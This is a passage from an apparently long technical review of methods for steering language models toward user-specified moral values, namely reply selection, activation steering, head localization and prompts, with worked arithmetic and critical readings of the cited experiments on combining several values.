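With Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics card, the distance rule took 221 seconds per moral question, while the prompt took 11. Scoring is slow because each value needs its own long prompt, and forcing the output into a fixed format slows the model further. The scores can be reused, so the distance rule takes less total time once more than 20 different vectors are applied to the same question and replies. That may happen with a survey question or a standard triage case, but it won't with one person's question about a friend.

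The rule also needs candidate replies, which a chatbot user doesn't supply. Ravichandran and colleagues list the fixed set of choices as a limitation of ALIGN, and the rule has the same limitation. A developer could have the model write several replies and choose among them, but the replies may all be alike. If 10% of the model's replies are close to the vector, a set of five will contain no close reply 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and a set of 20 will contain none 12% of the time.

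The developer could combine the two approaches by putting the vector in the prompt to steer the candidate replies toward it, then using the distance rule to pick the closest one. Adams and colleagues tested the rule only on existing replies, so their accuracies measure how well it chooses, not how close a newly written reply would come to the vector.

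## Using the vector to change activations inside the model

The distance rule chooses among finished replies and leaves the model unchanged. A developer who has the model's weights can also change its activations while it generates a reply, using the value vector to set the strength of each change.

The simplest activation direction for care is the difference in average activations between texts that express care and texts that express its opposite. With one direction vᵢ for each value, the new activations at a chosen layer are

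h′ = h + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_kv_k

Here h is the original activations and wᵢ is the strength the developer assigned to the level of value i. For example, low, medium and high could become −4, 0 and 4. The later layers then process h′ instead of h, which changes the probabilities of the next token.

### Finding the direction and limiting the push

Texts written for and against a value can easily differ in other ways too. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o (2024) for texts for and against security, one of Schwartz's ten values. The supporting texts often used words like "digital" and "financial", and only 3 of the 25 most frequent words on each side were the same. A direction computed from these texts would partly represent the topic of online banking. They then had GPT-4o write each opposing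 text as a counterpart to a supporting one, with the same situation and sentence structure. The two lists of frequent words then had 17 words in common, and the words only on the supporting list included "safe" and "secure".

Their method, ConVA, needs 100 such pairs per value. (The "value vector" in its full name is an activation direction, not a list of settings.) It trains a classifier on the activations,

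P(h) = σ(u · h + b)

where u and b are learned and σ, as in the DPO loss, gives a number between 0 and 1. The direction v is u scaled to length 1. ConVA has no fixed strength. It computes the smallest one that lifts P to a threshold P₀:

w = [σ⁻¹(P₀) − u · h − b] / ‖u‖

With P₀ = 0.95, σ⁻¹(P₀) is 2.94. If u · h + b is 0.5 for a token and ‖u‖ is 2, the strength is (2.94 − 0.5)/2 = 1.22. If u · h + b is 3.5, it is already above 2.94, so ConVA does not change the activation. ConVA applies this rule in every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where changes tended to make the text less fluent.

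A gate switches the intervention off for requests unrelated to the value. Jin and colleagues tested it on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) scored 47.6% on its own, 27.2% with ConVA but no gate, and 45.5% with both. Without the gate, the model therefore did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gate needs tuning for each value, and its threshold ranged from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement.

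Three people also judged the same model's replies to 100 dilemmas, such as whether to spend a bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for a child's education. The model answered each dilemma once with each of the three methods in the table.

| Method | Replies that put the requested value first | Fluent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Average difference, fixed strength | 47–52% | 85–86% |
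| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The prompt was a weak baseline. It contained only a definition of the value and a statement that the model had a high level of it. A reply that listed pros and cons without choosing would normally count as a failure, so an instruction to recommend the option that fits the value would probably have done better.

ConVA also worked about as well when the prompt asked the model to play someone who violates the value. This is useful to a developer who wants a setting users can't override, but less so to the person with the tax-evading friend, because their question may contain a good reason to depart from the usual settings.

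The threshold P₀ is the closest thing in ConVA to a setting for a value's level, but it applies to the classifier's confidence, not to how strongly the reply expresses the value. The rule can only raise a value, so "authority low" would need its own direction. Jin and colleagues set one value at a time. They report that in early attempts to set several at once, they had trouble matching the requested weights.

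### Why raising one value moves another

Suppose the directions for care and authority both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7. Adding w₁ times the care direction and w₂ times the authority direction moves the activations by w₁ + 0.7w₂ along care and by 0.7w₁ + w₂ along authority.

| Strengths (care, authority) | Movement along care | Movement along authority |
|---|---|---|
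| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| (1, 1) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| (1, −1) | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Raising only care also moves the activations along authority, by 70% as much. Trying to raise care while lowering authority produces less than a third of either intended change. Larger strengths don't help, because they multiply both columns by the same factor. If the directions were perpendicular, their cosine would be 0 and each movement would equal its strength.

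In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found overlaps this large, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 between value directions in Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They computed each direction by comparing activations under a prompt describing a person with the value to activations under a neutral prompt, so all the directions probably contain the difference between an opinionated persona and a neutral assistant. Jin and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 2 even for security and self-direction, which conflict in Schwartz's theory.

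Pan and colleagues' remedy is to work backwards from the movements the user wants. If G is the table of cosines between the directions (the Gram matrix) and w lists the requested movements, the strengths should be

α = G⁻¹w

Raising care alone means solving α₁ + 0.7α₂ = 1 and 0.7α₁ + α₂ = 0, which gives α₁ = 1.96 and α₂ = −1.37. The corrected push adds nearly twice as much of the care direction as before and subtracts some of the authority direction to cancel the authority that the care direction adds. Its length is 1.4 instead of 1. At a cosine of 0.85 it would be 1.9, so strongly overlapping directions need a larger push for the same result.

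### The net steering effect

The algebra guarantees the movement of the activations, but the replies still have to follow. To measure this, Pan and colleagues had a judge model, DeepSeek-Chat, compare each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same question and pick the one that placed more emphasis on a given value. Their measure is

net steering effect = share of wins on the target value − average share of wins on the other values

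If a reply steered towards care wins 70% of comparisons on care and 70% on everything else, the net effect is zero. The main test used Llama 3.2 3B (2024), 200 questions about climate, and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Each request raised one value and set the others to zero. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Wins on target | Wins on other values | Net effect |
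|---|---|---|---|
| One layer per value | 50.6 | 49.1 | 1.5 |
| Uncorrected sum | 55.2 | 49.4 | 5.9 |
| Corrected sum | 56.8 | 42.9 | 14.0 |

I don't think Pan and colleagues' numbers support their conclusion that existing methods raise all values about equally. A win rate of 49.4% is about what chance would give, so the uncorrected sum left the other values about the same and raised the target only slightly.

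Unexpectedly, most of the 8.1-point improvement came from less emphasis on the other values (6.5 points), with only 1.6 points from more emphasis on the target. The other values fell below their level in the unsteered replies, even though a zero in the vector was supposed to leave a value unchanged. Some of this drop may be unavoidable because the replies were limited to 256 tokens, so a sentence about social justice takes the place of one about costs.

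The effect varied widely by value. It was 23.2 points for social justice but 2.7 for future generations, where the steered reply won only 48.8% of comparisons on that value. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions, the correction raised the net effect from 1.0 to only 3.4 points.

The evidence for the correction is stronger with longer vectors. When Pan and colleagues used eight or ten values, the uncorrected sum had a net effect of about −3.5 points, so the other values gained more than the requested one. The corrected sum had a net effect of 9.0 points with eight values and 6.7 with ten.

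For example, when the model was steered towards social justice and asked how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, it gave a purely technical comparison under the uncorrected sum. Under the corrected sum, it kept the statistics, such as a 45% fall in unhealthy days, but related them to low-income and minority residents.

### Changing fewer parts of the model

Another way to keep values separate is to change only the parts of the network that matter for each one. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for these parts among the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They trained a classifier on each head's output for six dimensions: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In Qwen3-8B (2025), the classifier exceeded 80% accuracy on fewer than 3% of heads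 for any of the first four.

Suppressing the top 15% of heads for honesty cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while suppressing the same number of random heads cut it to 41%. Strengthening the top heads by adding the honesty direction to them had a much smaller effect, raising the share from 61% to 64% in Llama and from 62% to 69% in Yi-1.5-9B (2024). Evidently, a model can depend on a head for honesty without becoming much more honest when the head's signal is strengthened.

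To steer several values at once, Ma and colleagues add a weighted sum of the values' directions at each head. When they steered Qwen3-8B toward all six values, five improved but harmlessness fell from 66% to 60% on one set of 200 questions and from 70% to 66% on another. Either drop could be chance, but drops on both sets suggest that the effect may be real. The six weights were equal, so the test doesn't show whether different weights would make the replies express the values to correspondingly different degrees.

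*Geometry of Values* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the model's weights. Its data are 12,000 two-option dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against each other in pairs. Fine-tuning a model to prefer one side changes its weights, and the difference between the new and old weights is called a task vector, τ. Part of τ has nothing to do with values, since the model also learns to follow the instructions of the task. The remedy is to make τ perpendicular to a general instruction-following vector s, for which the standard formula is

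τ′ = τ − [(τ · s)/(s · s)] s

Arithmetic with what remained produced a model with the opposite preference. The experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters (2024). This method is less convenient than changing activations because the model's weights would have to be edited each time a user changed the settings between questions.

### Matching a requested proportion

In Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, the input is a pair of weights that add up to 1, one for utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences, and one for deontological reasoning, which judges it by duties and rules. Their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, starts with a switch between the two:

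1. Find the attention heads whose outputs predict both utilitarian and deontological judgements.
2. In the feed-forward network that follows the heads in each layer, find the units most closely aligned with the word "utilitarianism" and those most closely aligned with "deontology".
3. Where the two frameworks share heads but use different units, block the shared heads' influence on the units that belong only to the unwanted framework.

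Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) assigned 62% of the probability to the utilitarian label by default, and the switch changed this to 84% or 20%, depending on the direction. In Vicuna-7B (2023), switching towards utilitarianism lowered the share from 81% to 61%.

To get intermediate proportions, Yuan and colleagues record the activations with the switch in each position and extract a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d. They then make the smallest change to the activations that satisfies

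k(d − u) · h′ = log(α_D/α_U)

where α_U and α_D are the requested weights and k is a scaling constant. For 80% utilitarian, the right-hand side is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and for an even split it is 0.

The test used 495 moral dilemmas from Reddit. Each reply began with "From a", and the utilitarian share is the probability that the next word was "utilitarian" as opposed to "deontological". The table shows the average share for Llama 2, in percent.

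| Requested | Weights stated in the prompt | Convergent-Divergent Routing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99 | 83 |
| 70 | 91 | 72 |
| 60 | 76 | 62 |
| 50 | 37 | 51 |
| 40 | 10 | 41 |
| 30 | 3 | 29 |
| 20 | 0 | 17 |

The prompt had an almost all-or-nothing effect, while the new method came within five points of every requested level. The method was less accurate on the other two models, with errors of up to 14 points on Vicuna and 20 on Yi-1.5-6B (2024).

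This is good control over a label, which is not quite the same as control over reasoning. The method selects feed-forward units by how closely they align with the same words whose probability is then measured. People also read 100 replies from each of two models and found that the justification matched the named framework in 81% of Llama's replies and 85% of Vicuna's.

A 70% share means that the model labels about 70% of its answers utilitarian across many dilemmas, which also matches neither the target reading nor the weight reading. It suits a simulation of a population in which 70% of people reason as utilitarians. A person who gives consequences somewhat more weight than duties probably wouldn't want duty-based answers to 30% of their questions, and the prompt's switch-like behaviour might suit them better.

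### Compared with a prompt

Prompts did much better in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026). The questionnaire has 30 items and scores each of five moral foundations from 6 to 36. One persona prompt described someone who puts care and fairness first, and the other described someone who puts community, loyalty and tradition first. The researchers took the difference between the two personas on each group of foundations and added the two differences, for a maximum of 60 points. The total was 32.6 for Gemma 4 E4B (2026), 21.9 for Qwen3-14B (2025) and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B.

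The activation method added a loyalty direction, computed from one pair of sentences, at layer 15. In Gemma 4, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, while care and fairness each fell by almost 8. Subtracting the direction also raised loyalty, by 1.0 point, when it should have lowered it. The two Qwen models gave nearly the same score to all five foundations, which suggests that the intervention disrupted their answers without steering them.

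But Andersen and Dichas tested a minimal version of the method, with fewer pairs of texts than the 100 per value that ConVA uses, and at only one layer. They chose the vector's strength using NorMistral-7B, which failed their check that a model responds to the content of the items. The personas also had an advantage because they described the attitudes that the items measure. Jung and colleagues also found that a model's questionnaire answers poorly predict the advice it gives.

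Pan and colleagues compare prompting and steering more evenly, scoring written replies to the same 200 questions. A prompt that told the model to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points, against 14.0 for corrected steering, and the difference was not statistically significant. The prompt's effect varied by a factor of two between natural phrasings. Combining the two methods, with the strength adjusted, had a net effect of 27.7 points. For a developer who already has a working prompt, activation directions are therefore mostly useful as an addition to it.

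### Continuous strengths and discrete levels

A strength can be any number, so a developer can adjust what "medium" does without retraining the model or rewriting a prompt. When Yuan and colleagues tested Yi-1.5-6B, requesting 40% utilitarian produced 42%, and requesting 50% produced 70%. If the response is roughly linear between those points, an input of 43% would give an even split, but a control with ten-point steps can't be set to 43%. The same kind of adjustment can compensate for differences between models and between values that respond to different strengths.

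Fine adjustment doesn't recover what the encoding has already rounded away, because everyone recorded as "medium" still gets the same strength.

The usable range can also be narrow. In Andersen and Dichas's tests, the number of different scores NorMistral-7B gave to questionnaire items fell from four at strength 5 to two at 15 and one at 20. If a model can produce only three degrees of deference that readers can tell apart before its text deteriorates, a slider from 0 to 100 offers no more control than settings for low, medium and high. A developer could find the useful settings by generating replies at many strengths, scoring them on a scale like Kim and colleagues', and keeping only the strengths whose replies judges can tell apart.

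## Setting several values at once

Testing "care high" and "authority low" separately shows what each setting does alone, but a user's vector contains both. Six values with three levels make 729 vectors, too many to test one by one, so developers would like to predict what a vector does from what its settings do. Researchers call a method compositional if this works, but they use the word for three different claims:

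- *Effects add.* If Δ(c) stands for the changes in all the measured scores after setting c, then Δ(c₁, c₂) = Δ(c₁) + Δ(c₂).
- *There is no spillover.* Setting care changes the score for care and leaves the other scores where they were.
- *Held-out combinations work.* The model follows "care high, authority low" even if its training never paired those two levels.

A method can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Suppose that two settings have these effects on scores from −10 to +10:

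| Setting | Change in care | Change in authority |
|---|---|---|
| Care high | +4 | −2 |
| Authority high | −1 | +5 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

Here the effects add exactly, although each setting also affects the other value. In another model, each setting might affect only its own value, with changes of (+4, 0) and (0, +5), but both together might give (+4, +1) because a short reply has room for only one theme. A model that learned a separate way of writing for each combination in its training data could handle those combinations perfectly and fail on all others.

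Spillover does less harm when effects add, because a developer can calculate how much the settings will disturb each other and compensate, as Pan and colleagues do with activation directions. Otherwise, the developer has to test the combination.

### The product rule

For a model trained on labelled text, Bayes' rule multiplies p(y | x) by p(c₁, …, cₖ | x, y), the chance that reply y earns all k labels together. Estimating that chance directly takes texts that carry labels for every value. With two labels, it splits into

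p(c₁, c₂ | x, y) = p(c₁ | x, y) · p(c₂ | x, y, c₁)

Suppose the labels are independent given the reply, so that someone who has the reply in front of them learns nothing more about c₂ from hearing what c₁ was. The last term is then just p(c₂ | x, y). Repeating the step for each further label gives the product rule:

p(y | x, c₁, …, cₖ) ∝ p(y | x) · p(c₁ | x, y) · … · p(cₖ | x, y)

With this rule, six classifiers, one per value, cover all 729 vectors, including combinations that no training text carries.

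Take two replies to the tax question, where label 1 is "care high" and label 2 is "authority high":

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of label 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of label 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.126 | 0.072 |

The rule gives B a probability of 0.072/(0.126 + 0.072), or 36%. It assumes B earns both labels 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time. But annotators who find B caring may tend to find it dismissive of the tax office. If B earns both labels only 10% of the time, its product is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and its true probability is 19%. If everyone who sees respect for authority in B also sees care, B earns both 30% of the time and its probability is 42%. The separate labels are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which probability is right.

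The assumption is about the labels of one fixed reply, so care and authority can be closely related across replies without violating it. If a judge always gives the same text the same labels, the assumption holds automatically, because the text determines the labels.

FUDGE, a method from 2021, uses classifiers that read the text so far and estimate whether the finished text will have each requested attribute. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) explains that FUDGE multiplies these estimates by the probability of the next token, assuming that the attributes are conditionally independent. That assumption is harder to defend when a reply is only half written. Suppose that half of all replies with a certain opening end up caring and half end up deferential, but only 5% end up both. Multiplying the estimates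 gives a 25% chance of both, five times too high, so FUDGE would favour an opening that seldom produces the reply the user wants.

Even when the product rule is exact, the effects of two labels add only in log-odds, so a claim that two values "compose additively" is incomplete without the scale. In the example, label 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by 4 and label 2 divides them by 3, so together they change the odds from 3:7 to 4:7. This raises the probability of B from 30% to 36%. Label 1 alone raises it to 63% and label 2 alone lowers it to 12.5%, so adding the two changes in percentage points would give 46% instead.

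### One value at a time

The most detailed measurements of combined settings come from prompts. Kim and colleagues first steered ten models towards single values, as a baseline for the combinations. They used 32 values: 12 based on Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations, seven duties such as gratitude and keeping promises, and seven kinds of rights. They took 100 questions from each of five existing collections, and the models answered in at most 100 words. For each value, they requested settings of −2, −1, +1 and +2. Their evaluator scored the replies from −10 to +10, and they recorded the gain, which is the score of the steered reply minus the score of the reply to the question alone.

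The models fell into three groups. All date from 2025 except Phi-4, which is from 2024.

| Response to the settings | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak, especially for negative settings | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Strong in both directions | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

In one test, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them and asked whether to give up a planned luxury to donate to charity. Grok 4 chose to keep the luxury. Phi-4 proposed splitting the money between the luxury and the charity, and praised this as a way for altruism and personal fulfilment to coexist, which does not fit well with the views of the person described.

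The values also differed in how much the prompt could raise or lower them. Conformity barely moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when set higher in the prompt but hardly fell when set lower. Security mostly moved down, because the models' ordinary replies already supported it strongly and left little room for an increase.

This lack of room makes the asymmetry between positive and negative settings harder to interpret. If the default score is +6, a positive setting can add at most 4 points, but a negative one could subtract 16. Negative settings should therefore produce larger changes for values that models already favour. But Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their defaults for benevolence and universalism even at −2, which the scale can't explain. Their training as helpful assistants is a more likely cause.

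When prompts conveyed the level through three sample texts, the models ranked in roughly the same order, but the extremes were less pronounced. Kim and colleagues also tested two methods without a written setting on Qwen3-32B, including one based on activation directions. Both gave only weak control. In Arabic, Chinese and Korean, positive and negative settings had roughly symmetric effects on benevolence, power and achievement. But this test used only Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-32B, none of which is in the weak group, so it doesn't show that the asymmetry occurs only in English.

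### Pairs, and five values together

Kim and colleagues chose similar, opposed and mixed pairs of values from each theory and requested intensities of (+2, +2), (+2, +1), (+1, +2) and (−2, −2). They plotted each result as an arrow from the default reply to the steered one, with one value on each axis.

For similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, the reported effects were roughly additive. The arrows for (+2, +1) and (+1, +2) each leaned towards the value with the higher setting, as requested. For opposed values, models tended to favour one over the other. For example, when the prompt rejected both conformity and hedonism, the two scores should have fallen together, but often one fell sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose.

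The direction of an arrow is a lenient test of additivity. Suppose that +2 on one value alone gains 5 points and +2 on the other alone gains 4, with no spillover. If the effects add, the pair should gain (5, 4). A gain of (2.5, 2) has the same direction but is half as large. The end of the scale can also hide additivity, since two settings that each lift a score from +5 to +9 can't lift it to +13 together. A stricter test would compare each pair's gain with the sum of the two single gains and leave out scores near the ends of the scale.

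None of the pairs had one value high and the other low, so these results are little help in predicting the response to a request like "care high, authority low". Only the test with five values combined positive and negative settings. In it, Kim and colleagues assigned the levels +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five different arrangements. The value set to +2 largely determined the outcome. Negative settings mostly weakened a value without turning the reply against it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, the positive setting usually prevailed and pulled benevolence back towards neutral. When universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even if the prompt asked for slightly more of it.

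One of the paper's example prompts describes a person who strongly values pleasure, weakly values achievement and power, weakly rejects independence and strongly rejects excitement. The prompt asks the same question about the luxury and the charity. The paper prints replies from six models, and all six keep the luxury, giving pleasure as the main reason. GLM-4 adds that it values success only slightly, not enough to outweigh the comfort.

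If the settings are read as weights, this answer is sensible, because one value has to determine the choice between the two options and the prompt makes clear which matters most. If they are read as targets, the answer falls short, because it should have expressed all five values at their own levels. That is difficult in 100 words, and a question about charity gives little opportunity to reject excitement. Longer replies to questions that involve all five values would show whether the strongest setting suppresses the others or just takes up the available space.

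The sample of vectors was also small. The five levels can be arranged in 60 ways, and five values with four possible strengths each make 1,024 vectors. Adams and colleagues used a different task, measured which reply the model chose, and found that accuracy fell as the vector grew longer. The two results are consistent, because a model that follows mainly the strongest setting will choose correctly less often as more settings matter.

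### Building a value from its parts

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can set a value through narrower or neighbouring values instead of describing the value itself. For example, they replaced benevolence with caring and dependability, and conformity with obeying rules and not upsetting other people. The table shows the replies' average scores on the scale from −10 to +10.

| Value | Parts | Negative setting: parts / set directly | Positive setting: parts / set directly |
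|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.7 / −3.3 | 6.7 / 6.5 |
| Conformity | Rules, interpersonal conformity | −1.7 / 4.7 | 7.5 / 7.1 |
| Face (public image) | Power, security | 3.9 / 5.1 | 7.6 / 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 4.0 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 6.7 |

For positive settings, setting a value through its parts worked about as well as setting it directly. But when the prompt rejected conformity directly, the replies still supported it, scoring 4.7. When the prompt rejected conformity's two parts instead, the score fell to −1.7. So the models could oppose conformity, but the direct setting did not get them to do so. Conformity as a whole may be too abstract to act on, while breaking a rule or upsetting someone suggests specific behaviour.

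Splitting a value into parts doesn't always help, however. It made the negative setting less effective for humility and helped only slightly for face. Both scores stayed well above zero however the request was worded. A developer could easily try splitting a value that responds poorly to its setting, but would have to check the result for each value.

### Combinations missing from training

A chat model is trained on so much text that nobody knows which combinations of values are missing from its training data. With control tokens, the developer chooses the training data and can deliberately leave combinations out.

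In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested control of emotion and dialogue act together, using everyday dialogues labelled for both. Dialogue acts include asking a question and giving information. Of the 24 combinations, 18 appeared in training and six were held out for the test. The base model was DialoGPT, a dialogue model from before 2021. With control codes in the style of CTRL, 43.2% of replies had the right dialogue act on combinations seen in training, compared with 33.5% on held-out ones. For emotion, the share fell from 71.3% to 67.3%. DialoGPT without any control had the right act in 27.8% of the held-out cases, so the codes added 5.7 percentage points there.

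Joining separately learned settings can fail more drastically. One method that Zeng and colleagues compared learns one internal prompt for each emotion and one for each act, and places them side by side. When they plotted the joined prompts, the 24 combinations had almost collapsed into four points, one for each act, with little difference left between emotions.

Their own method, DCG, produces the prompts for all attributes with one shared network and adds a second loss. For a dialogue d, a reply r and its correct combination c, this loss is

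−log { P(r | d, c) / [P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′)] }

where the sum runs over combinations c′ with at least one wrong label. The loss is small only if the reply is much more probable under its own labels than under the wrong ones, so a model that ignores one of the labels does badly. In terms of the tax example, a caring reply that defies the tax office would have to be more probable under "care high, authority low" than under "care high, authority high". With DCG, accuracy on held-out combinations was only 0.4 points lower for emotion and 0.1 points lower for dialogue act. It reached 39.0% for acts on these combinations, better than the control codes, though the codes were still about four points ahead on the familiar ones.

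The test has two weaknesses. The familiar and held-out combinations came from different dialogues, so the six held-out ones may have been harder. The classifier that checked the dialogue acts also had a correlation of only 0.39 with human judgements.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) address the first weakness in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, consists of four sets of customer reviews labeled for sentiment, topic, tense and similar attributes, in up to 40 combinations. In the easiest test, they leave out one combination, train on the others, and repeat this until each has been left out once. In a harder test, they leave out half the combinations. In the hardest, they train on as few combinations as possible while keeping each individual attribute in the training data.

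Which half they leave out matters a great deal. Imagine care, authority and loyalty with two levels each, which makes eight vectors. A developer could train on four of them in such a way that every pair of levels still occurs, for instance care high with authority low. The other four then contain no new pairs. Or the developer could train only on vectors in which care and authority have the same level, and test on those in which they differ. Zhong and colleagues measure this difference by counting how often each pair occurs in the two halves. If pair i has share pᵢ in training and qᵢ in the test, the divergence is

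D = 1 − Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

D is 0 for the first way of splitting the eight vectors and 1/3 for the second. The benchmark uses splits with a high D. On one dataset, CTRL and DCG lost almost no accuracy with random halves, but 5.7% and 2.0% of it with these splits. Random splits are even more misleading for long vectors. With six values and three levels, "care high, authority low" occurs in 81 vectors, and about 40 of them would remain in a random half.

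The next table shows percent accuracy on familiar combinations, then on held-out ones. Distributional Lens learns from texts labelled for single attributes, then searches for a region that satisfies all the requested attributes. Llama 2 and ChatGPT (both 2023 versions) received five examples in the prompt.

| Method | One left out | Half left out | As many as possible left out |
|---|---|---|---|
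| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Distributional Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| Llama 2 | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

DCG had almost closed the gap in the dialogue test, but it lost nearly 20 points in the hardest test here, more than the older control codes did. Distributional Lens was the best of these methods on familiar combinations but lost about 30 points or more on new ones. The figures average over the attributes in a request, so they don't measure how often a method gets all of them right. If a method gets each of two attributes right 70% of the time and the errors are unrelated, it gets both right only 49% of the time.

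Zhong and colleagues propose a remedy based on meta-learning, in which training rewards changes to the model that also help on related tasks. Each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training texts and compute the change to the model that would reduce its loss on them.
2. Apply this change to a temporary copy.
3. Test the copy on texts that recombine the same attributes. If the batch contains "positive, past tense" and "negative, present tense", the test uses "positive, present tense" and "negative, past tense".
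4. Add the two losses, with a weight on the second, and update the real model to reduce the total.

A change that only memorises the batch does badly in step 3, so training discourages it. The procedure improved accuracy on held-out combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain was 3.6 points, but the median was only about 0.6. The procedure also needs recombinations in its training data, which the hardest test doesn't provide.

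Writing the attributes in words may help more. Zhang, Glass and He fine-tuned GPT-2 small (2019) on commands such as a request for a short sports report. For one topic at a time, they left the length out of that topic's training commands, so the model saw sports and lengths only in separate commands. It got both topic and length right in 59.3% of texts for these combinations, compared with 61.2% when training included them. A version of FUDGE in which a single classifier judged the whole command fell from 91.4% to 54.8%. On restaurant and shop reviews, with five sentiments and five lengths, it fell from 64.0% to 4.6%, close to the 4% expected from guessing among 25 combinations. These drops show what can happen when one classifier has to learn the combinations itself. They don't count against the product rule, which uses separate classifiers.

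### From topics and tenses to values

These held-out tests cover topic, emotion, sentiment, length and style, using models from 2023 or earlier. Such attributes can vary almost independently of one another. For example, a hotel review can be negative in either the past or the present tense. Leaving "negative, present tense" out of the training data creates an artificial gap, and a model that has learned both attributes has the information it needs to produce the missing combination.

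Combinations of values are often rare in datasets because few people endorse those values together. For example, few people write in praise of both strict tradition and constant novelty, and the texts that do may be untypical. Correct replies are also harder to identify. Anyone can check whether a review is negative and in the present tense, but careful readers may disagree about whether advice on the tax question can be fully caring and fully deferential at once. For these reasons, losses with value tokens could well be larger than those in the table.

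The small loss with written commands suggests that prompts may work better than value tokens for new combinations. But the models in the five-value test were given descriptions of all five values, and the strongest setting still dominated. The main difficulty with prompts may therefore be deciding between values, while with trained tokens it may be that some combinations are missing from training.

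A direct test for values would copy the second way of splitting the eight vectors by training on texts in which care and authority are both high or both low, then testing on the mixed cases. If "care high, authority low" produces replies that are high on both, the model has learned a single dimension for the two values instead of the separate dimensions the developer wanted.

### When interference is not a defect

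Stimulation is opposite security and tradition on Schwartz's circle, so if a developer raises stimulation and the security score falls, the model may be reproducing a pattern found in people.

This is a fault only if the vector also sets security, for example to medium, in which case the model should keep it at that level. If the vector sets only stimulation, lowering security a little is a reasonable guess about a person with that stimulation level. Corrections for spillover, such as Pan and colleagues' method, don't distinguish between these cases. They cancel every overlap between directions, including any that reflects how the values are related.

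Some connections between values are errors in any case. For example, raising stimulation should not also raise tradition, because the two are opposed on Schwartz's circle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score this kind of error in *Human Values Matter*. They mainly study a simulated community of language-model agents that share factories and compete for resources, but they first check whether their prompts change the agents' values as intended. Each of Schwartz's ten values has one prompt to strengthen it and one to suppress it. After each prompt, GPT-4o (2024), Qwen2.5-32B (2024) and Mistral Medium (2025) answered two value questionnaires.

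To get a score for consistency with the circle, the researchers took published correlations between people's values. For each target value, they listed the values with a correlation above 0.08 as related and those below −0.2 as opposed, and ignored the rest. The score is

consistency = (related values that moved with the target + opposed values that moved against it) / (all related and opposed values)

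Suppose stimulation has two related values (self-direction and hedonism) and three opposed ones (security, conformity and tradition). If a prompt for more stimulation raises both related values and lowers security, but also raises conformity and tradition, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

The average scores were between 0.47 and 0.51 for all three models on both questionnaires, which is close to chance. If each value moved up or down at random, about half of the movements would be in the predicted direction, for a score of about 0.5. The chance score would be slightly lower if some values didn't move, because those count as wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the scores high and conclude that the changes largely fit Schwartz's theory, but on this evidence, the side effects of the prompts have no clear relation to the circle.

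The prompts should even have made a good score easier to get. The prompt that suppresses self-direction tells the agent to prioritise obedience, tradition and the security of established norms. An agent that follows it will move at least three opposed values in the predicted direction, whether or not the model has learned how values are related.

The scoring method may be partly responsible. The published correlations use values centred on each person's own average, so a high score on one value must come with lower scores on others. The models' changes are measured in raw scores, which can all rise together. If every prompt raised or lowered all ten values at once, every related value would count as right and every opposed value as wrong, and the result would depend only on how many of each are on the list. Centring the models' answers and reporting related and opposed values separately would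 remove this problem. Shuffling the order of the values on the circle and scoring the models again would show what score to expect by chance.

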